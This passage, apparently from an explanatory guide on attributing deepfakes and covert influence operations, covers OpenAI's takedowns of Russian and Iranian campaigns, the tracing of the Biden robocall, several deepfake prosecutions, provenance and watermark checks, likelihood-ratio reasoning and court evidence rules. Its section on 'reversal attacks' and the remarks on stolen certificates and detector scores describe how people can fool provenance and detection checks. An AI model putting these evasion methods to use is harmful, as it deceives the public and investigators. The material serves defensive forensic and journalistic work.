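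The operators wrote in Russian, used VPNs and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. One of them also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels posing as outlets for countries such as Germany and the United States, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' posts. Readers might have noticed that some of the channels shared the institute's posts, but only OpenAI could see that one user was making logos for all of them.

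Public evidence supported the same conclusion. An article on the institute's website called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours. *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the article was probably machine-translated from one of them. OpenAI also checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that at least three of the listed experts were current or former Council experts, and none had heard of the institute.

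These checks establish that the institute was deceptive, but they provide much less evidence of who controlled it. Israel has a large Russian-speaking population, so Russian prompts and a translation error would also fit operators in Israel. OpenAI does not explain how it located the users behind their VPNs. It found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine their relationship with the operators, so it names a country but no organisation.

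### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at news editors. The Russian campaign is unusual because OpenAI learned about it mainly from the operators' paperwork. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign content. A search for AI-generated posts would therefore have missed most of their ChatGPT use.

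Their reports described the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation whose leader, "Mia Clark", did not exist. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the operators discussed wages, hiring and dismissals at the centre. OpenAI inferred that they controlled it, since an outside observer or ordinary employee would have had little reason to write about such decisions. The centre's staff in Latin America apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. A journalist who traced an article only as far as its author would have found someone who had done the research in good faith.

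The operators made some fakes with ChatGPT. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) mentions false leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. One fake recording imitated an employee of Bolivia's state water company and warned that the government would cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny. The internal reports let OpenAI connect public incidents like this one to a single group. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that some of the campaigns had not previously been attributed to Russia.

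People may exaggerate in internal reports because they want to look successful to their superiors. The operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima from a fake government address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the controversial nationalist Stepan Bandera. Bot Mutiny reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value. An investigator needs separate evidence for each incident, ideally a draft or instruction that predates it.

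The evidence for a particular organisation was even weaker. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a reported successor to the influence operations of Russia's Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Members of Politology might do that, but a competitor or client might too. Antoniuk says the evidence suggests a connection, but OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to Politology or to any government agency.

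The operators behind Bogus Bylines used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published under those names in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. An editor saw only one freelance writer with a plausible email, but OpenAI could see the same group of accounts drafting pitches for all seven. The prompts were mostly in Persian, and the accounts appeared to originate in Iran. The work resembled that of a company running campaigns for hire, but OpenAI could not identify the company.

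A mixture of unrelated jobs can also suggest that the operators are a business. In an earlier Russian case, OpenAI (2025) found that the people promoting a fake African news brand were also making advertisements for Russian companies, including unlicensed online casinos. OpenAI considered this consistent with a marketing firm that sold covert influence alongside ordinary advertising. Such evidence shows how the operators earn money, but it may not identify the client who wanted the propaganda.

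### What platforms add

Platforms have data about a campaign that AI providers lack, including logins, devices, advertising payments and contacts between accounts. They can use this data to group accounts even when the operators made every post by hand or with an open-weight model.

In its threat report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta traced 157 Facebook accounts and 17 Instagram accounts to China but named no organisation behind them. The accounts, which Meta removed, had targeted people in Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan, and some had profile photographs that were probably AI-generated. Meta linked the network to two others it had removed in 2022 and 2024. It also removed 658 Facebook accounts that targeted Romania. Their operators had hidden their location behind proxy servers. Such reports usually list the number of accounts and describe the network's behaviour but leave out most of the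 login evidence, so outsiders can rarely repeat the analysis.

Platforms sometimes name the company behind the accounts. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reports that Meta banned the Israeli firm Stoic in 2024 and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI had found Stoic's operation generating articles, comments and false biographies for fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook and X.

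Companies can see more when they exchange leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation, prompted by a tip from WhatsApp, into a group in Cambodia that ran investment and romance scams. Shared reports can also expose an operator who changes tools. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI links people it had banned the year before to a campaign that Anthropic had exposed, and credits the detail in Anthropic's report for making the link possible. Neither company could have seen the switch between models in its own logs.

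### The Biden robocall

The fake Biden call of January 2024 is one of the best-documented cases because investigators could compel people to answer. FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), from the American telecommunications regulator, reconstructs how Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged it:

1. On Saturday 20 January, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance who worked as a street magician and knew how to use AI tools.
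2. The magician made two versions of the recording with ElevenLabs' software and sent them back the same day. Kramer's father paid him $150 through the app Venmo.
3. Kramer gave the recording and a list of voters to a calling company, Voice Broadcasting.
4. He told the company to display the phone number of a New Hampshire Democrat who was running a campaign to support Biden.
5. On Sunday evening, Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls.

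When the news coverage alarmed the magician, Kramer wrongly told him that nobody could trace a call with a false number. The number on a recipient's screen is only a label. Phone companies also record which company handed them each call, so investigators can trace a call back one company at a time. An industry group that does this found that Lingo Telecom had put some of the calls on the phone network. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corp. Life Corp. said that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had used its equipment, and that Kramer was Voice Broadcasting's client.

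The FCC cites a response from Life dated 7 February for that last link. If the date covers the whole response, investigators had Kramer's name 17 days after the calls and more than two weeks before the magician told NBC News his story on 23 February. Kramer admitted responsibility three days later. The magician's account and the subpoenaed emails provided details missing from the phone records, including who wrote the script and why Kramer chose that phone number. Kramer also understated the number of recipients, telling investigators that he had sent the call to 5,000 people, a little over half the number in Life's records.

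The call records led to Kramer, who had not needed to use ElevenLabs' voice software himself. The company's records would have led instead to the magician, who, according to Kramer, did not know how the recording would be used.

The legal outcomes were mixed even though nobody seriously disputed who had arranged the calls.

| Proceeding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| FCC case against Kramer | $6 million penalty in September 2024 |
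| FCC case against Lingo | $1 million settlement in August 2024 |
| Criminal trial in New Hampshire | Acquittal on all charges in June 2025 |
| Voters' civil suit | Judgment against Kramer on all four claims, damages for three voters and a permanent ban on similar calls |

The FCC set its penalty at $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had individually verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was serious. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) charged Kramer with 13 counts of voter suppression and 13 of impersonating a candidate, one pair for each of 13 residents who had received the call. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports his acquittal.

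According to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Kramer argued in his defence that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, making it a meaningless straw poll. The civil case relied on other laws, including the federal Voting Rights Act. The League of Women Voters says the three companies involved settled before the judgment against Kramer. Tracing had identified who was responsible for the calls, but a jury still had to decide whether they were a crime.

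### Three more identifications and one open case

In January 2024, teachers at Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, were emailed a recording in which the principal appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The decisive evidence came from Google's records for the sender's account, which police obtained. The account's recovery phone number belonged to the school's athletic director. School network records showed that he had used AI tools. Outside experts found signs of AI generation and editing in the recording. Their findings supported the case but could not have identified him.

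According to the charging documents, one teacher had forwarded the recording to a student she knew would spread it. The first person to post it was therefore probably not the person who made it, and tracing the posts alone might have led police to a teenager. In April 2025, the athletic director took a plea deal in which he accepted that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but did not admit guilt. The court sentenced him to four months in jail for disturbing school operations.

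Microsoft had an advantage in the Storm-2139 case because the misuse took place on its own service. Members of the group collected customers' exposed credentials, used them to reach Microsoft's AI tools and sold access to others. The buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, and a court allowed it to seize a website the group depended on. Members then began arguing online about who would be identified, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another.

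In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. Microsoft named the defendants in a civil complaint, so its claims about them are allegations.

Even without legal powers, journalists can sometimes identify a person who has been careless online for years. In May 2025, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the investigative group Bellingcat and the Danish outlets Politiken and TjekDet identified a hospital pharmacist near Toronto as a key figure behind MrDeepFakes, the largest website for sexual deepfakes. They used leaked data and public web records to link online accounts to him. The site shut down at about the same time. Running it for years had required accounts, domains and payments, and each was a chance to reuse an email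 address or username. Identifying him did not identify the site's many users, who had made and uploaded the videos.

Investigators had much less evidence to trace the 2023 Slovak election recording. Two days before the vote, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to talk with a journalist about buying votes. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The clip appeared during the legally required silence before the election, which limited what the media could say about it. When last reported, nobody had publicly identified its maker. The inquiry into the Taylor Swift images also identified no individual, though it led to an anonymous community.

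### What the successful cases had in common

In the robocall case, the name came from a phone company's customer file, and in the school case, it came from a recovery phone number. Neither record had anything to do with AI. Pindrop's analysis of the Biden recording correctly identified the voice tool, but that only narrowed the list of suspects to ElevenLabs' customers. The reporter in the mayor case might therefore learn more from a fake newspaper's advertising account than from another detector.

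Legal power also mattered. Within weeks of the calls, the FCC could require answers from every company in the chain, all of them in the United States. American investigators have no equivalent chain to follow when a campaign is run from Russia through a VPN, which helps explain why OpenAI's reports usually identify only a country. A hostile government is also unlikely to tell them who owns an email address or a bank card.

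Repeated activity also helped investigators. MrDeepFakes operated for years, and the Russian and Iranian operators wrote many prompts and reports. The Slovak clip was a single recording, and no one has publicly linked it to a person through phone company, payment or email records. Someone who makes one fake, posts it from a new account and never returns gives investigators very few chances to catch a mistake.

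### Why published cases overstate success

Companies choose which investigations to publish and seldom describe those that failed. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many investigations OpenAI opened. If a company investigated 200 suspicious groups, traced 30 to a country and published only those, every published investigation would be a success, but the company's real success rate would be 15%.

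The operators in these reports are also easier to catch than others because they used a commercial chatbot that kept records, and some used it to write reports about their own deception. OpenAI notes that one Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" emphasises open-weight models running on local machines. More careful operators may therefore be missing from its case files.

A published case can also look more complete than it is. A country, a company and an individual are very different answers to the question of who was responsible, but headline writers tend to treat any of them as solving the case. OpenAI did not publicly name an organisation or a person as responsible for any of the five operations it reported from 2026. Most of the evidence for the countries is in private logs, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if OpenAI had attributed an operation to the wrong one.

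## Combining the evidence and stating how sure it is

Suppose the reporter now has four clues about the mayor video. A classifier attributes it to one company's generator, and a detector finds that company's watermark. The company matches the clip to a customer account, and a leaked email address connects the account to a political consultant. Any of these clues could be wrong, and their combined strength depends on whether they support the same claim or separate claims in a chain.

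### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues worked out what an automatic checking tool could safely conclude from different mixtures of evidence. They assumed that a company generates a file in a secure data centre, attaches a signed provenance record, adds a watermark and stores a perceptual hash. The watermark and the perceptual hash each lead to a stored copy of the record. Edits, attacks and server failures can affect any of these, which gives 60 combinations of results:

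| Confidence | Combinations | What the tool finds |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | A signed record, attached or recovered through the watermark, whose exact hash fits the file |
| Low | 10 | A watermark that leads to a record whose exact hash doesn't fit |
| Lowest | 18 | A perceptual hash match, but no watermark that leads to a record |
| None | 12 | None of these |

The tool can reach high confidence in two ways. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the file still has a validly signed record whose exact hash matches the file, so the tool can ignore the other evidence. In the other four, the attached record is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored record that matches.

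Both routes depend on the exact hash, which any re-encoding changes. The TikTok copy of the mayor video would get only low confidence, even if its watermark survived and led to the right record. This seriously limits tracing, because investigators mostly work with recompressed copies. The figure of 20 out of 60 is a count of possibilities, so it doesn't mean a third of files would pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable evidence until more companies sign their content.

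They exclude perceptual hashes from the high-confidence routes because different pictures can share a hash and because an edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its hash. Even when a perceptual hash leads to a record whose exact hash matches the file, they call the result only a "possible match" until a person has reviewed it. This seems stricter than necessary, since the same exact match is enough when a watermark leads to the record.

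Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools show only high-confidence results, because people may trust weaker ones too much. But people may then come to distrust any file without a verified origin, including a witness's genuine footage of an atrocity, so tools might also need to display a notice that the origin is unknown.

The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* cites an outside expert, Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at Berkeley. He thinks industry-wide adoption would make it much harder to deceive the public, although skilled individuals and governments could still get around the tools. Microsoft had made no binding commitment to follow the recommendations.

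### Reversal attacks

Correct technical results can still mislead people. In one example of a reversal attack from Young and colleagues, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, and the tool accurately records that AI modified part of it. A website then reads only the watermark and labels the photograph as AI-generated, so viewers dismiss a real event. If the mayor really had taken the envelope, an ally could discredit a photograph of it this way without forging any mark.

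Young and colleagues suggest showing which part of the picture changed, next to a thumbnail of the original. Viewers could then see that the edit affected a patch of wall, not the envelope. In the opposite attack, someone uses a stolen certificate to give an AI image a camera's signed record. A checking tool can catch this if somebody has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date.

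The edited photograph also shows why several positive results may provide no more evidence than one. The signed record, the watermark and an AI detector could all correctly indicate the use of AI because of the same small edit, but even together they would not show that the scene was fake.

### What a match is worth

Rare sources cause the same problem for attribution as rare fakes do for detection. Suppose one in 1,000 uploads to a platform comes from model X, and a classifier catches 95% of that model's uploads with a 1% false positive rate. Among 100,000 uploads, it finds 95 of the 100 from X but also flags 999 others, so only about 9% of its matches are correct.

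Odds make it easier to add more evidence. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a match from this classifier, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. If the pieces of evidence are independent, then

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence.

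The odds that an upload comes from X start at 1 to 999, and a match raises them to 95 to 999. Suppose the file also has an encoding setting that appears in half of X's videos and one in 200 other videos. The setting has a likelihood ratio of 100, so the odds become 9,500 to 999, a probability of about 90%.

The same evidence leads to very different answers from different starting points:

| Chance that X made it, before testing | After the classifier's match | After both signals |
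|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 5 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The first row fits a platform that scans every upload. A reporter whose clip came with a caption naming X might reasonably start nearer the last row. But if the reporter uses the caption to set the starting figure, they can't count it again as new evidence.

### Signals with a common cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the signals are independent, both among videos from X and among videos from other sources. Suppose the reporter's second signal is another classifier with the same error rates, trained on the same sample clips. Treating the two as independent would again raise the probability from 9% to 90%.

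But both classifiers may mistake TikTok's compression for a trace of model X. Suppose the second classifier repeats 80% of the first one's false alarms and confirms 97% of its correct matches. After a first match, a second match then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.97 / 0.80, or about 1.2, and raises the probability from 9% to 10%.

Other kinds of evidence can have a common cause too. A dozen news articles may name the same culprit because they all rely on one company's analysis. Two accounts may share a network address and a device because their owners live together. An investigator can check each new clue by supposing that the earlier ones were misleading and asking how likely the new one would still be. If it would still be very likely, it adds little.

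### Doubt along the chain

Independent evidence for one claim makes that claim stronger, but a conclusion that depends on several claims is weaker than any of them. To name the consultant as the person who ordered the mayor video, the reporter has to be right about four things:

1. The company's model generated the video.
2. The company matched the video to the right account.
3. The leaked email address correctly identifies the account's owner as the consultant.
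4. The consultant ordered the video, and nobody else was using the account.

If the reporter is 90% sure of each of the four links and the possible errors are independent, the probability that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the reporter would have to be about 97.4% sure of each link. If the errors are connected, the probability could be anywhere from 60%, if no two links can fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together.

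Listing the links separately shows where more work would help. If three links are 99% certain and one is 60% certain, the whole chain is only 58% certain, and perfecting the three strong links would raise that by less than two percentage points. Investigators can sometimes avoid a weak link altogether. In the Biden robocall case, phone records led to the man who arranged the calls, so identifying him did not depend on knowing which tool had made the voice.

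### How much certainty a decision needs

Someone who has to act on an attribution needs to compare the harm of acting wrongly, *a*, with the harm of wrongly doing nothing, *b*. Acting causes less expected harm when the probability that the attribution is right is above

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If leaving a fake online would do four times as much harm as briefly hiding a genuine post, a platform should hide the post when the chance that it is fake is above 20%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is about 91%. No general rule sets these ratios, and people will disagree about them, but these examples show why one threshold can't suit every decision.

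The decisions also require proof of different things:

| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to establish | Consequences of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a post | The content breaks the platform's rules, whoever made it | The platform can usually restore it |
| Banning an account | The account broke the rules, and preferably that nobody had stolen it | The owner may lose contacts or income |
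| Naming a state | The people responsible were acting for its government | A false accusation may cause a diplomatic dispute and is hard to withdraw |
| Winning a civil case | Usually, that each part of the claim is more likely true than false | The wrong person may pay damages |
| Convicting someone | Every element of the crime, beyond reasonable doubt | An innocent person may go to prison |

A platform therefore doesn't have to identify anyone before it removes a sexual deepfake. Naming a state as responsible requires much more evidence than showing that the operators are in that country, because private companies and independent propagandists work there too.

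Analysts often express their confidence in words, which readers may interpret differently. American intelligence agencies have tried to reduce this problem with a common scale, on which "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. They separately rate their confidence in the underlying evidence as low, moderate or high. On this scale, it would be only "likely" that the consultant ordered the mayor video. OpenAI wrote that the accounts promoting the Burke Institute "very likely" originated in Russia, but readers could take that as 80–95% only if OpenAI used the words the same way.

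Forensic examiners often report a likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court, which knows the other evidence. The European network of forensic institutes has a verbal scale that labels a ratio between 10 and 100 as moderate support. The classifier's ratio of 95 would be in that range, although "95% accurate" sounds much stronger.

Some detectors don't give investigators enough information for this calculation. Young and colleagues recommend that companies give trusted partners a "real" or "fake" label without a score, because scores help attackers learn how to evade the detector. Without a score, though, investigators can't tell a borderline result from a clear one. Young and colleagues estimate that companies' own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They warn that as detectors improve, people will trust them more, so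 the remaining mistakes could do more damage.

### What courts accept

In a jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may see an item, and the jury decides whether all the evidence together justifies a verdict. To show that an item is authentic under the American federal rules, the party presenting it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims.

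In *State v. Amyda*, decided on 9 October 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court considered how a similar state rule applies when a defendant suggests that a video is a deepfake (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never recovered the device that recorded it and couldn't establish the file's history. But she recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court held that this was enough to admit the video. The defence had given examples of convincing deepfakes but no evidence that anyone had manipulated this recording.

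Federal rule-makers have drafted a stricter test for disputes of this kind. Furman (2026), in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out draft Rule 901(c), which has two steps:

1. The party challenging an item presents enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated at least part of it.
2. The party offering the item then has to show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

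According to the draft's notes, recognition by a witness would not ordinarily be enough for the second step, because a good deepfake may fool the witness too. The committee has not proposed adopting the rule and is keeping it in reserve, partly because judges have reported few such disputes. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) puts the number at 15 of 931 judges surveyed, which can't include cases where nobody challenged a fake.

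Draft Rule 707 would matter more for attribution. It covers AI output that a party presents without an expert but that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. A printout from a classifier that identifies which model generated a video would probably be covered. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the result reliably. Furman says judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. For the mayor video, that would mean tests on clips that TikTok had already compressed.

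This rule isn't close to taking effect either. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a higher committee sent it back for revision in June 2026. A month earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

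Courts can penalise the use of a fake without finding out which tool made it. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California judge ended a civil case in September 2025 because the plaintiffs had intentionally submitted false evidence, including deepfake videos. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge's reasons for identifying a deepfake, which included monotone speech and mouth movements that didn't match the words.

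The judge also rejected an attempt to shift the blame to the woman the videos supposedly showed. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6 Plus, which can't run Apple's AI features. This was weaker evidence than the visible flaws, because people can edit metadata and an old phone can hold a video made with other software. The judge had suspicions about other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise for a forensic analysis.

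Visible flaws will become less useful as generators improve, and the Canadian Judicial Council warns judges not to rely on them. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reported the release of its guidance in October. The guidance isn't binding. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that it separates three questions:

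- Authentication concerns whether there is evidence that an item is what someone claims it is.
- Reliability concerns whether the court can reasonably depend on it for a particular purpose.
- Weight concerns how much it matters beside the other evidence.

The Council accepts deepfake detectors as an aid but not conclusive proof, and wants an expert to explain a detector's method and error rates. It also tells judges to notice when a witness can say only that somebody else sent them a video. The reporter could say little more than that about the Facebook copy. Lee adds that a claim of fabrication needs its own evidence, such as unexplained edits or a missing original. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage was fake.

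Prosecutors may have to prove both that content is AI-generated and who was responsible for it. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) reports that a jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in what it calls the state's first deepfake prosecution. It treats the case as an example of how hard such proof has become.

A synthetic video can be unfair evidence even when no one disputes who made it. In Arizona, Christopher Pelkey's sister made an AI video of him to address the court that was sentencing his killer. An appeals court later set the sentence aside because the judge had relied on the video. Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that the court found the video carried "undue emotional weight".

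### A checklist of common errors

Before publishing, the reporter can check the story for these mistakes:

- Treating the absence of a mark as proof of authenticity.
- Treating the first visible poster as the maker.
- Treating the tool's owner as the actor.
- Treating a classifier's 95% detection rate as a 95% chance that a match is right.
- Treating a valid signed record as proof that an event happened.
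- Treating any use of AI as proof that an event didn't happen.
- Treating an account's owner as its user.
- Treating a country as its government.
- Giving the confidence of one link as the confidence of the whole chain.
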